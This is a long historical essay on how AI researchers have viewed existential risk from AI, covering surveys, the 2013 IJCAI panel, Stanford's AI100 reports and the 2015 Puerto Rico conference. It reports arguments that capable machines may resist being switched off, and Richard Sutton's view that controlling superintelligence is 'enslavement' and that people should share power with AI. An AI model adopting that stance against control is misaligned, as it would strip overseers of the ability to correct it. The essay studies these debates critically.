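AI researchers now expect human-level AI sooner than they did, and many give disaster a substantial probability while thinking a good outcome more likely. The best evidence is an October 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, which is 13 years earlier than the date in the group's 2022 survey. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

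Sampling people who published at a leading venue is much better than sampling those who attended a meeting on AGI. But only about 15% of those invited took part, so the share of the whole group holding a given view could lie anywhere in a range of 85 percentage points, compared with 71 for the most-cited authors Bostrom surveyed. Volunteers still give more alarming answers than this broader group. Three-quarters of the forecasters described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%.

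In 2024, AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi of IBM Research, chose 24 researchers for a new panel on the future of the field. AAAI published their findings in March 2025 (AAAI 2025). Seven of the researchers had also sat on the 2009 panel: Horvitz, Selman, Etzioni, Tom Dietterich, Alan Mackworth, Peter Stone and Milind Tambe. Russell was also on the new panel. As in 2009, most members worked at universities, though the chair now came from a company, Horvitz was still at Microsoft, and two others had posts at Sony.

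Unlike the 2009 chairs, Rossi also surveyed the wider profession. AAAI staff prepared and sent out the survey, and 475 people responded, 67% of them mainly academic and 19% from corporate research. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* reported that 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that more computing power and data for existing kinds of model would produce AGI. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reported that 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly.

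Neither answer is an estimate of existential risk. A researcher who doubts that larger models alone will lead to AGI may still expect it by another route, and one who favours caution may do so because of ordinary harms such as errors and bias. The doubts about scaling also date from around the start of 2025, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

A still larger survey suggests that existential risk is not researchers' main worry. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam, writing for the team, reported "a very different story" from the headlines about researchers who fear extinction. Because the question was open, the answers show which worry came to mind first but don't measure how probable people thought it was. A researcher who put the chance of extinction at 10% might still have named misinformation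 or surveillance, which are already happening. The London and Berkeley results can therefore both be accurate.

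## The 2013 IJCAI panel and Stanford's One Hundred Year Study

In August 2013, around the time Müller and Bostrom were polling researchers, five speakers debated similar questions in Beijing at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), the field's main international gathering. They disagreed about how dangerous advanced AI would be. In early 2014 Eric Horvitz, who had convened the AAAI panel, proposed that Stanford University report on AI and its effects every five years for at least a century. He listed loss of control among the study's topics, but its first panel of experts spent little time on it.

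### Five speakers in Beijing

Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, organised and chaired the session, "The Future of AI: What If We Succeed?" He had not been on the 2009 panel. The Future of Humanity Institute (2013) announced the session for Friday 9 August. One of the speakers, Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, gave the fullest account of it in *IJCAI 2013 Panel* (Bryson, 2013). She wrote it later that month because she was already starting to forget the details.

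The hall was full, and fuller than for many of the plenary sessions, though several speakers had expected a small audience on a Friday afternoon with no more research talks to follow. The turnout showed interest rather than agreement, but the interest came mostly from people who build AI systems, whereas some AAAI panellists in 2009 had thought the sense of urgency came from non-experts.

Russell argued that because AI researchers want to create intelligent systems, prefer more intelligent ones and believe they can succeed, they ought to ask what happens if they do. In *The Future of AI*, he said success would be the biggest event in human history, "and perhaps the last event in human history". The argument does not depend on when success will come, so slow progress does not answer it. Slow progress was the closest thing to a reason that the AAAI chairs had given for their scepticism, and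 Russell in any case thought progress was accelerating. He also treated commercial competition as part of the problem, telling the audience five months before Google bought DeepMind that an "industrial and military AI race" was under way.

As Bryson remembered it, Russell wanted AI researchers to organise themselves the way scientists working on biological weapons had under President Nixon, and to do better than the physicists had. This model was more demanding than the one the AAAI chairs had chosen, because Nixon ended the American programme of offensive biological weapons, whereas the Asilomar biologists carried on with their research under safety rules.

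In *The one sure prediction*, Henry Kautz of the University of Rochester, AAAI's president from 2010 to 2012, predicted only that all predictions about AI's effects would prove wrong. He thought people recognise a technological future only when it is almost upon them, which leaves little time to change it. Early preparation may therefore address the wrong danger, and later preparation may come too late. His list of possible effects included mass unemployment and both the loss and the expansion of freedom.

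Kautz also described a way AI could lead to human extinction without anyone losing control of a machine. In his scenario, robots first keep elderly people company and look after children. Adults with poor social skills then come to prefer robots to other people, the preference extends to life partners, and humanity moves towards "voluntary extinction". Finally, the rest of the living world recovers from the damage people have done. Kautz may have been partly joking, but he was a recent president of AAAI presenting a slide on human extinction at the field's main conference.

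### What chimpanzees show about intelligence

Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute was the bluntest about the danger, calling advanced AI "very, very risky, potentially terminal", though he said its benefits could be just as big. He saw no reason to think that human intelligence is a ceiling, or that machines would take long to get from the level of a "village idiot" to that of Einstein. As evidence that intelligence confers power, he cited chimpanzees, whose survival now depends on a more intelligent species. He combined these points with Omohundro's argument that machines with ordinary goals will tend to acquire resources and resist being switched off.

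In *We're Already Succeeding & It's Already Scary / Wonderful*, Bryson drew a different lesson from chimpanzees. She argued that a brain three times the size of a chimpanzee's is "not a big deal", and that people became really different only in the last 10,000 years, through writing, cities, organised religion and agriculture. She thought AI already had this advantage.

If Bryson was right that power comes mainly from knowledge that many people have built up and shared, a machine that made itself more intelligent in isolation would gain less power than Sandberg feared. But a machine with access to that knowledge could be dangerous well before it became superintelligent. In Bryson's own worst case, people lose their autonomy and can no longer express themselves freely, and the global ecosystem suffers catastrophic disruption.

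The two also differed on how much control designers have over a machine's goals. The five principles of robotics that Bryson helped write for a British research council in 2011 treat robots as manufactured tools for which people are responsible. She held that because people build robots and determine their goals, they can decide whether a robot suffers when neglected or insulted. Her main recommendation was that AI with a human-like personality should not care about social status, so that it would neither suffer from being subordinate nor want to dominate.

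That would remove one possible motive for a machine to resist people, but not the one Omohundro had described, since status is not among his chess-playing robot's goals. Sandberg listed translating human values into code as an open research problem. He also proposed research on law-abiding machines and better ways to measure progress in AI. He expected early safety work to produce results easily because so few people had tried it.

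In Bryson's account, Sebastian Thrun, who had led the development of Google's driverless car, was "extremely optimistic" and perhaps wanted the audience not to be afraid. The blogger apicciano, in *Microsoft Executive to Fund Study to Examine Effects of Artificial Intelligence!*, quotes him telling The New York Times in December 2014 that "A.I. is taking over". Given his optimism the year before, he was probably predicting that people would use AI widely rather than warning about it.

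### Whether humanity faces existential threats at all

In the discussion, the speakers argued about whether humanity ever faces an existential threat. Bryson accepted that people predict the apocalypse far more often than mass destruction happens, but pointed out that disasters have wiped out cultures, languages and species. One of the optimists, whom she chose not to name, replied that only particular groups had died out, never everyone, and Bryson answered that "groups are getting bigger."

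Her answer is somewhat persuasive, because a failure in a connected world can reach more people than one confined to a single society, but it does not establish that a disaster could kill everyone. The optimist's appeal to history is also weak, for the reason Shulman and Bostrom gave against Chalmers's argument from evolution. People can look back only on a history in which humanity survived, so they can infer little about how likely extinction is from the fact that it has not happened.

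Industry had little to do with the session. An academic chose the subject and the speakers, and Russell thanked AIJ, the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, for funding it. Of the five people on stage, only Thrun had strong company ties, to Google and to Udacity, the online education company he had co-founded. He was also the one Bryson singled out for his optimism. The commercial-reassurance hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the evidence is slight because it rests on one man. Bryson's phrase "one of the optimists" also implies that there was at least one other, who must have worked at a university.

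### How AI100 grew out of the 2009 panel

Horvitz had found the AAAI study useful but too short. He wrote in 2014 that many of the questions it raised "would not be easy to address in a single setting". According to Grosz and Stone, many favourable responses to the 2009 panel also encouraged him to design a successor. He approached colleagues at Stanford in early 2014, and the university accepted his proposal that June. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, began in December.

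Horvitz wanted a university because he thought it would be the most stable host. He also knew Stanford well, having earned a doctorate and a medical degree there, as The Stanford Daily's *Stanford to host 100-year-long Artificial Intelligence study* (2015) noted. Stanford's president, John Hennessy, who also sat on Google's board, welcomed the study as a conversation about how AI would affect "our children and our children's children".

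A standing committee with rotating membership runs AI100, and a Stanford professor is its faculty director. Every five years the committee recruits a separate study panel, sets its task and gives it about a year to write a public report. Stanford archives the reports and related papers so later panels can check earlier expectations.

Four of the seven members of the first standing committee had been on the 2009 panel: Horvitz, Alan Mackworth, Tom Mitchell and Barbara Grosz, who chaired the committee. The others were Russ Altman, Deirdre Mulligan and Yoav Shoham. The present chair, Sheila McIlraith, was also on the 2009 panel. AI100 thus took people as well as questions from AAAI. None of the original seven came from the organisations that were warning about superintelligence, such as Bostrom's institute at Oxford.

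The *January 2015 Newsletter* of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, reported that Horvitz had provided the initial funding. Grosz's slides from 2015 refer to "donors", probably meaning Horvitz and his wife, Mary. The gift was an endowment, a fund whose investment returns pay for the work, and Horvitz's slides from December 2016 describe it as lasting as long as Stanford exists. Accounts from the time name Horvitz himself, not Microsoft, as the source of the money.

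### Loss of control as an open question

Horvitz set out 18 topics for AI100, including "Loss of control of AI systems", in the 2014 memo that Grosz called the donors' "framing memo". He wrote that people had voiced this concern for over a hundred years, and that scientists as well as science fiction writers had raised it, whereas in 2009 he and Selman had attributed it to "lay people".

Horvitz described two ways people might lose control of AI systems. The systems might improve slowly and insidiously, so that nobody notices when control is lost, or they might develop quickly into a powerful intelligence. He asked whether such outcomes were possible, how they might arise, what people could do to make them less likely, and what research would help explain "the rise of a dangerous superintelligence". He did not answer these questions, whereas the AAAI chairs had already stated a conclusion,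 "overall skepticism", and recommended telling the public about it.

Three other topics in the memo touch on the same concern. Under "Safety and autonomy", he asks how designers could specify safe behaviour and verify that a system keeps to it in situations nobody foresaw. He also asks whether a system could recognise that it does not know enough to act, and turn to people for help. In the other two, he treats fear of AI as the problem. Under psychology, he asks what lies behind fears of superintelligence and how popular media add to them, and under communication, he asks about fear slowing research.

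The memo can therefore be read as public relations, because it includes a plan to study and calm people's fears, or as support for safety research, because the managing director of Microsoft's main research laboratory requests such research in it. MIRI, which had campaigned on the subject for years, took the second view. It counted two of the 18 topics as what Bostrom called the control problem, but noted that there was no word on when anyone funded through AI100 would work on them.

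Horvitz expected the harm from delays in putting useful AI to work, which he counted partly in lost lives, to "continue to outweigh" the concerns some people had voiced. He gave no figures for this judgement. He was also comparing a loss that was already occurring with one that might never occur but could be permanent, so his conclusion depends heavily on how probable he thought the second was.

### Horvitz's own answer in January 2015

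Horvitz soon gave his personal answer to the question he had left open in the memo, just after Microsoft's researchers had won attention for Cortana, the company's voice assistant. In a video marking an AAAI prize he had received for his work, he mentioned the long-term concern about losing control of certain kinds of intelligence and said, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." The BBC reported the remark in *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief*, a month after the physicist Stephen Hawking told the broadcaster that AI could end the human race.

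Horvitz sounded surer than in 2011, when he told NPR he had mixed feelings about the Singularity. He expected people to be "very proactive" in how they used AI systems, so his forecast depended on their taking precautions that worked. This view gives no reason to oppose research on control, and it may explain why he was willing to pay for a study of a danger he did not expect.

In the same video, he described AI as the next, "if not last", enduring battlefield between the big IT companies. He said competition between the voice assistants of Microsoft, Apple and Google would increase investment in research, and that AI took up over a quarter of his laboratory's attention and resources. A company in that position would gain if the public stayed calm about AI. The BBC's report therefore includes both his reassurance and a commercial motive for it, but nothing to show that the motive influenced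 what he said. Horvitz had been giving mixed and mostly calm answers since 2009.

Microsoft does not seem to have had an agreed message. In the same week its co-founder, Bill Gates, wrote, "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence." The Robot Report contrasted his remark with Horvitz's. Gates expected machines to do many jobs at first without being superintelligent, and to become a serious concern a few decades later. He said he did not understand why some people were not concerned. Gates had a far larger financial interest in Microsoft than Horvitz did, so the two men's views do not fit a simple account in which a financial interest makes people less worried about AI.

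### The reports of 2016, 2021 and 2026

The standing committee had expected to have several years to prepare its first report, but it shortened the schedule because public interest in AI was growing so fast. The report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, appeared in September 2016. Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin chaired the 17-member study panel, which included five people from the 2009 panel. Three of the 17 worked for companies: Astro Teller at Google's X laboratory, Ece Kamar at Microsoft and Rodney Brooks at the robot maker Rethink Robotics.

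The panel reported finding "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It added that nobody had built machines with lasting goals and intentions of their own, or was likely to in the near future. Horvitz quoted both sentences in his slides that December under the heading "On Concerns with 'Rise of the Machines'".

The word "imminent" limits the finding a great deal. Gates, who expected no trouble for decades, could have agreed with it, and so could Russell, who had told Etzioni's pollsters that superintelligence was more than 25 years away. The standing committee had asked the panel to cover 15 years of daily life in a typical North American city. That scope left little room for the long-term questions in Horvitz's memo and excluded military uses.

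Grosz and Stone recalled that the panellists also deliberately gave little weight to positions they considered excessively optimistic or pessimistic, because they wanted a balanced and sober assessment. But whether fear of losing control is excessive was one of the questions AI100 had been set up to study, so the panel assumed part of the answer by setting such views aside at the start. It drafted most of the report in one day of intensive writing in February 2016 and revised it over the following months, which was not much time for a question that had divided the speakers in Beijing.

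The panel said that attempts to regulate AI in general would be misguided, because AI is not one thing, and called poorly informed regulation that stifles innovation "a tragic mistake". AI companies would have liked this position, though critics now accuse the frontier labs of wanting the opposite. The panel also wanted AI systems to be open enough for independent academics, government experts and journalists to check them for fairness, security and privacy, which companies would have liked less.

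The second report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, appeared in September 2021. Michael Littman of Brown University chaired the panel, which was more worried about AI than the first panel and thought it urgent to consider the downsides of its widespread use. The panel concentrated on harms from existing systems, and the most pressing dangers it listed included discrimination, disinformation and the habit of treating AI as a cure for every social problem.

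AI100 published its third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired a panel of 12, including Peter Norvig, who wrote the textbook with Russell. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, picks out its warnings about the cost of data centres, serious security flaws that AI systems have found in code, and how little say the public has had in the way companies build AI. The panel thinks that adding ever more data and computing power, the method behind the main advances of the past five years, is reaching its limits. It also warns that the report will be out of date by the time readers see it.

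Wooldridge said that since 2021 powerful general-purpose AI tools had gone from "a point of speculation to an everyday reality". This undercuts one of the first panel's reasons for setting general intelligence aside. In 2016 it had written that every AI application needs years of focused research and its own careful construction, and two years later Grosz and Stone still called general-purpose AI science fiction. The panel underestimated the generality that AI would reach within the 15 years it was considering, though today's tools are not superintelligence, and their existence does not show that people will lose control of them.

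### A Microsoft researcher's gift

Counting company employees greatly understates Horvitz's influence over AI100. He proposed it, paid for it, wrote its framing memo and sat on the committee that set the first panel's task. He used his own money, though much of it presumably came from his long career at Microsoft. Of the four kinds of involvement, industry had a strong role in setting the agenda and only an indirect one in funding.

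That involvement is hard to reconcile with the idea that fears about AI originated in industry. Horvitz did not invent or promote the concern. He traced it to older sources, and within weeks of the study's launch he said publicly that he did not expect it to come true. A company researcher trying to advertise AI's power by frightening people would have encouraged the concern.

Commercial reassurance is a more plausible explanation. Horvitz, who funded the study, was a senior employee of Microsoft, which was competing in AI, and the study's first report calmed the public and opposed broad regulation. But an endowed university study is poorly suited to that purpose. Microsoft could have commissioned a single report and kept control of it. Horvitz instead gave the money to a university permanently, under a committee whose members change, and asked in writing how a dangerous superintelligence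 might arise. Nobody in 2014 could know what the panels of 2021 or 2026 would conclude.

The academics around Horvitz were no more worried than he was. Grosz and Stone, both professors, dismissed general-purpose AI more firmly than he had in his memo, and university researchers made up most of the panel that saw no imminent threat. A company salary does not explain their calm. As in 2009, the most likely explanation is that they judged the future by the specialised systems they knew. The 2016 report does not attribute views to individuals, so it cannot show whether Teller, Kamar and Brooks were any calmer than the other fourteen members.

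## The Puerto Rico conference of January 2015

In the first days of January 2015, a month after AI100 began, about 80 people met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a conference called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". The Future of Life Institute (FLI), then less than a year old, organised it. FLI is a non-profit that works on extreme risks from powerful technologies. The planning committee included both chairs of the 2009 AAAI panel and the three founders of DeepMind, which Google had bought a year earlier.

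### How the organisers won over AI researchers

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, founded FLI in the spring of 2014. His co-founders were his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the Harvard doctoral student Viktoriya Krakovna and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. Tegmark recalls in *Life 3.0* (2017) that about thirty students, professors and others came to the first meeting, at his house, on 15 March. They agreed that FLI's first major goal should be to make AI safety research mainstream.

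To do that, FLI needed the field's leading researchers. Tegmark expected them to be wary of a controversial subject and of a conference run by "outsiders they didn't know". FLI therefore banned the press, chose a beach resort in January, made attendance free (Tallinn paid) and gave the meeting "the most non-alarmist title we could come up with". Tegmark thought the most important step was working with Stuart Russell, who had organised the 2013 panel in Beijing. With Russell's help, FLI brought AI leaders from universities and companies onto the organising committee.

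Tegmark was writing as FLI's founder, in a book that celebrates its success, but he had no obvious reason to invent the detail that AI researchers didn't know FLI and needed persuading. His account also fits poorly with the idea that fear was being used as advertising, since an advertiser would be unlikely to keep journalists out and choose a soothing title. The tone stayed mild in the documents that came out of the weekend, which a later Bloomberg Businessweek article, *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question*, describes as "predominantly upbeat". But companies worried about bad publicity would also have liked the soothing title and the absence of journalists, so the mildness fits a commercial motive for reassurance as well as it fits FLI's own explanation.

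The Future of Life Institute (FLI) ran the meeting under what it called Chatham House rules. The usual Chatham House rule lets people use what they hear at a meeting as long as they don't reveal who said it. FLI's version, described in its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), was stricter. The organisers promised that nobody would share anyone's talks or statements without permission.

As a result, the slides are the main evidence of what people said. FLI links to slides for 13 of the 17 talks on the programme. The exceptions are the talks by law professors Ryan Calo and David Vladeck, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, and Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX. The evidence is therefore most limited for two of the speakers with the largest business interests, and there is almost none for the panel discussions.

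### From jobs to the intelligence explosion

The conference opened on Saturday 3 January with survey talks on law, economics, human-level AI and the long-term future. Between that afternoon and Monday morning, each theme had a three-hour session, typically with a few 20-minute talks and a panel.

The economics session was about how to gain the benefits of AI without harming workers. The MIT economist Erik Brynjolfsson had set out the problem that morning. Steam engines and their successors replaced muscle power but still needed people to direct them, so they mostly made human work more valuable. Computers now supply mental power, and Brynjolfsson (2015), in *AI and Economics*, asked whether they would complement workers or replace them. His colleague McAfee described how American productivity and output per person had pulled away from employment and family income, which he called "the Great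 Decoupling". Manyika, in *Can technology and productivity save the day?*, used research by the consultancy McKinsey to trace how innovation had driven economic growth since 1750. The session widened the agenda, since the AAAI chairs had published nothing on employment in 2009.

On Sunday morning participants discussed how and when people would create human-level AI. The organisers postponed all discussion of its consequences until the afternoon. Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), had given his forecast the day before in *Creating Human-level AI*. He put the chance at 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2040, with a 10% chance that it would never happen. His 2040 date matches the overall median in Müller and Bostrom's survey. He also projected from past trends that a computer would be world champion at the board game Go in 2025. DeepMind's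 program beat one of the world's best players in March 2016, so even a researcher who expected fast progress had underestimated it.

Tom Mitchell, who had left the 2009 panel wanting to be more outspoken, talked about his own research. He argued in *Raising a Computer* that a good path to strong AI is to raise machines that learn many things over years, with some human guidance. His program NELL had been reading the web day and night since January 2010 and had collected 90 million candidate beliefs. He listed many things it lacked, including a deep understanding of single sentences, a grasp of time and goals of its own. His slides contain nothing about risk.

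Dileep George of Vicarious, a small company trying to build human-level AI, saw "no way" to solve the fundamental research problems within five years and a better than even chance of solving them in ten to twenty. But George, in *Working towards human-level intelligence*, also argued that an intelligence explosion would limit itself, because a machine would run out of data. He cited a theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality. Suppose a machine's only source of information about the world, *X*, is a body of data, *Y*. Whatever conclusions *Z* it computes from the data cannot contain more information about the world than the data did:

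*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

Reanalyzing the same data therefore adds nothing, and new data arrive only as fast as events occur. George asked how long a superhuman AI that knew nothing about gravity or the Earth's motion would take to discover that a year lasts 365 days.

The theorem is sound, but it limits only how much information the data contain. A more intelligent system could find a great deal that people had missed in the same data. George's example is also weaker than it seems. The sun moves against the stars by about one degree a day, so an observer who measured this for a few days, and assumed that the sun would continue round the whole sky, could estimate the length of the year to within about two weeks. Still, some facts take time to observe, and experiments in biology or engineering could slow even a very intelligent machine.

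The Sunday afternoon session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", covered likely outcomes, containment and whether "friendly AI" was feasible. Nick Bostrom, Bart Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke. The panel included Shane Legg of DeepMind, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London, Vernor Vinge and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. In 2009, AAAI's panel had assessed Vinge's ideas without inviting him. Two critics of the AAAI panel, Wendell Wallach and Bill Hibbard, were also in Puerto Rico.

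Sutton took superintelligence seriously but did not want to control it, and he called control "the enslavement problem". He defined a slave as someone who works for another against their will, and warned that people who make superintelligent slaves will have superintelligent adversaries. He doubted that anyone could forbid or control the technology, because it was worth too much to too many independent actors. He advised people to give up their "sense of entitlement" and share power with AI.

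Sutton's objection applies to machines that people restrain by force, but Russell and others wanted to shape machines' goals. A machine that shared its users' goals would not be working against its will, so by Sutton's definition it would not be a slave. His argument does count against relying on containment alone.

The final session, on law and ethics, openly involved commercial interests. The organisers asked how to improve legislation "to best protect the AI industry and consumers". They observed that if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 annual deaths on American roads, the makers would receive 16,000 lawsuits instead of 16,000 thank-you notes. Google was developing such cars, and its general counsel, Kent Walker, was on the panel. The speakers included Vladeck, who had run consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. The industry's interest in this session was in limiting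 its liability for accidents, which has little to do with human extinction. Critics now say the frontier labs do the opposite and seek burdensome rules.

### Counting the industry participants

Five of the eleven members of the scientific organising committee worked for Google or Microsoft. Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded DeepMind, which Google had bought, Peter Norvig was a director of research at Google, and Eric Horvitz was at Microsoft. The other six were academics: Brynjolfsson, Russell, Selman, Shanahan, Tegmark and Francesca Rossi. FLI described Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman only as founders of DeepMind, so a reader who didn't know about the purchase would have counted one Google employee on the committee instead of four.

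The table sorts the 77 people on FLI's list of participants by main affiliation, using their biographies and the conference programme.

| Main affiliation | People | Share | Largest groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 32 | 42% | MIT, Harvard, Berkeley |
| Institutes concerned with existential risk | 18 | 23% | Future of Humanity Institute 6, MIRI 5, FLI 5, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk 2 |
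| AI companies | 15 | 19% | Google, including DeepMind, 11; Vicarious 2 |
| Investors | 4 | 5% | Founders Fund 2 |
| Others | 8 | 10% | Musk, Manyika and six more |

Several people fit more than one row. The Oxford and Cambridge institutes belonged to universities, and at least three of the five people listed under FLI also worked or studied at one. Moving all these people to the university row would raise its total to at least 43. Tallinn, listed as an investor, co-founded two of the risk institutes. Richard Mallah, listed under AI companies because he led research at the software firm Cambridge Semantics, was also a member of FLI.

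The list is not an exact record of attendance either. Neither Horvitz nor Norvig is on it or in the group photograph, so they probably helped plan the meeting but did not attend. FLI's caption names seven people who are not on the list, including the writer Sam Harris.

However participants are counted, Google had the largest delegation, about one participant in seven. Seven of its eleven people worked on AI. The others were Walker; Betsy Masiello, a senior manager for public policy; Charina Choi, who ran executive communications for Google's research division; and Steve Crossan, who led its social-impact work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. A company interested only in the science would have had little reason to involve a lawyer, a policy manager and a communications specialist, so their presence suggests that Google expected the discussion to affect its legal position or public image.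 It does not show which conclusions they favoured.

Companies had a smaller role on stage than on the committee. Hassabis and George gave two of the 17 talks, academics gave 12, and Manyika, Tallinn and Musk gave the other three. Four of the 15 panellists named in the programme worked for AI companies, two of them for Google.

Looking only at speakers' employers also misses some ties to industry. At the end of his talk, Mitchell thanked Google, Yahoo!, Microsoft and Intel alongside American public funders. His university salary therefore didn't make him independent of the industry, although nothing in his talk obviously served these companies.

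Five of the 25 panellists Horvitz and Selman listed in *Report from the Panel Chairs* were in Puerto Rico, all of them academics: Selman, Mitchell, Margaret Boden, Tom Dietterich (by then AAAI's president) and David Parkes. Five is too few to show how opinion within the panel had changed, and those who came may have been the ones most open to the subject.

### Selman on what had changed since 2009

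According to Selman, the 2009 panel had felt no urgency, but by 2015 he saw a "change in sentiment among a good fraction of AI researchers" because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

According to Selman, the main reason was that machine perception was "starting to work (finally!)" after more than fifty years. Researchers had built methods for reasoning, planning and making decisions, assuming that something else would supply a description of the machine's surroundings, but for decades nothing could do this well. Selman said that even Stanley, the driverless car that Sebastian Thrun's team built in 2005, drove around "blind". Once machines could see and hear, researchers could apply the older methods to the real world. His example was RoboBrain, a project in which robots learned from video to recognise what people were doing, anticipated what they would do next, and planned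 sequences of hundreds of actions.

Selman's explanation implies that progress can be sudden even when each part of the field advances slowly. If reasoning and planning are useless without perception, improvements in them have little visible effect until perception works, and then they all take effect at once. An observer who judged the field by its practical results in 2009 would have missed the progress in reasoning and planning that could not yet be used.

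He gave several other causes of faster progress. Deep learning used ideas from the mid-1980s that had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data to succeed. He admitted that researchers had not predicted this and that many had abandoned neural networks. Large numbers of people were supplying data that helped machines learn human concepts, and companies were building big engineering teams, such as the one behind IBM's question-answering system Watson. He also cited "strong commercial interests" from Google, Facebook and Baidu, "at a scale never seen before in our field".

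Commerce therefore helps to explain the growth of concern, though not in the way critics describe. Companies paid for faster progress, which made human-level AI look closer. Researchers who thought it was closer took the warnings more seriously, whether or not any company wanted people to worry.

Selman's reasons explain why researchers thought advanced AI was closer, but they do not show that it would be dangerous. They still weaken the 2009 panel's scepticism, since researchers who had been calm because AI progress was slow had good reason to worry more when it sped up.

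The change may also have had a social cause. Tegmark writes that many of the AI researchers he knew who had some concern before 2015 hesitated to voice it, for fear of looking like "alarmist technophobes". Publicity in 2014 probably made it easier to speak. That year Russell, Stephen Hawking, the physicist Frank Wilczek and Tegmark published an article on the risks in the Huffington Post, after The New York Times and other newspapers had rejected it, and Bostrom's book followed. Some of the shift Selman noticed may therefore have been researchers voicing concerns they already had. He gave no figures, and no survey had asked the same researchers the same question in both years, so nobody can say how much each cause contributed.

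Selman was still unsure how far progress would go. He expected that combining perception, learning, reasoning and planning would be a "game changer", but he listed common sense and the deeper meaning of language as important unknowns. His example was a sentence about a large ball that crashed through a table because "it" was made of Styrofoam. A person knows at once that "it" is the table. Language models can now easily work out such references too.

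He also reported "no consensus on what should be done". He thought the most promising course was to add safeguards that keep an AI system's behaviour within acceptable limits. Researchers might prove mathematically that a system will obey certain constraints, although this is hard when it has to work in new or unpredictable surroundings. They might also build separate AI modules to monitor a running system. The 2009 panel had already recommended research on verification, so Selman's view of how urgent the problem was had changed more than his view of how to address it.

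Conn (2017), in *Bart Selman Interview*, quotes Selman two years after the conference as "quite certain" that the risk of a catastrophe from AI is "not zero". He thought that even a small probability deserves serious work when the consequences could be very large. But he thought this was a job for a specialised group of researchers, and that not everyone needed to worry.

### Russell on the arms race and on misconceptions

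In his talk *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, Russell repeated much of his Beijing argument but explained the commercial race in more detail. He described "an industry arms race" in speech, text understanding, object recognition, automated vehicles, domestic robots and intelligent assistants. Few people will use a speech recogniser that makes constant mistakes, so improving a bad one earns little. Once a system is good enough to use, he argued, small improvements are "worth billions". Companies then have a strong reason to invest in making AI more capable, whether or not anyone knows how to control it.

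Russell treated competition between companies as one source of the danger. He expected commercial and military momentum to keep increasing, making control harder the longer people waited. He added that developing standards would take time and that enacting global regulation would take longer, "if it's needed". A speaker seeking licensing rules for big companies would probably have been less hesitant about regulation.

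He also went through several misconceptions about AI:

- Machines do not have an IQ that rises steadily with computing power. Russell expected them to advance along narrow corridors of ability, with general intelligence coming later. He quoted a 2014 article in *Harvard Business Review* which predicted that by 2025 machines would have a higher IQ than 90% of Americans.
- Few AI researchers believed that superintelligence was imminent. But breakthroughs are hard to predict, so he thought a "non-negligible possibility" in the medium term was enough reason to start work.
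- A dangerous AI would not need an army of robots. An internet connection would be enough, since people also change the world largely through words.
- Nor would it need to turn malevolent. Competent decision-making in pursuit of the wrong goal would suffice.

The last point was central to his talk. Russell defined the problem as AI that is "incredibly good at achieving something other than what we really want". He warned that if designers leave some human values out of a machine's goal, the best plan for achieving that goal will often push the omitted values to an extreme.

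A small example shows why. Suppose a machine divides 100 units of resources between two things people care about, *x* and *y*, and that the result is worth *x* × *y* to them. The best division is 50 and 50, worth 2,500. If the designers tell the machine to maximise only *x*, it will choose 100 and 0, which is worth nothing. The machine needs no ill will towards *y* to do this, because it can use every unit for *x*. The more capable the machine is, the more completely it can carry out the bad plan. The example assumes that the machine pursues its goal without limit and that nobody corrects it, and critics can reasonably dispute both assumptions.

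Russell answered those who said that superintelligence would never happen with a story from physics. On 11 September 1933, Lord Rutherford dismissed talk of power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about what is possible, but it is only one case, and people remember it because of how it turned out. AI's pioneers made the opposite mistake and expected success far too soon.

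His solution was "provably beneficial" AI. In one approach, inverse reinforcement learning, a machine infers what people value from how they behave, so nobody has to write a complete list of human values. He acknowledged that people are irrational and inconsistent and that values differ between individuals and cultures. He also pointed out that even machines less intelligent than people will need to understand human values to work alongside us. This gave companies a practical reason to pay for the research, since a household robot that misunderstood its owner's wishes would sell badly. Anticipating that some might call him a Luddite, he said that he did not want to stop AI research, and that safety should be as much a part of AI as containment is of fusion research.

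### Who recruited whom?

The case that companies drove the conference starts with the committee, where they held almost half the seats. Google sent the largest delegation, which included people whose job was to look after the company's interests. DeepMind also influenced FLI's founder, Tegmark, who visited its London offices in late January 2014, just after Google bought the company, and came away with "a visceral feeling that success was a real possibility". Tallinn, who paid for the conference, had been a DeepMind investor and director, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Jaan Tallinn*.

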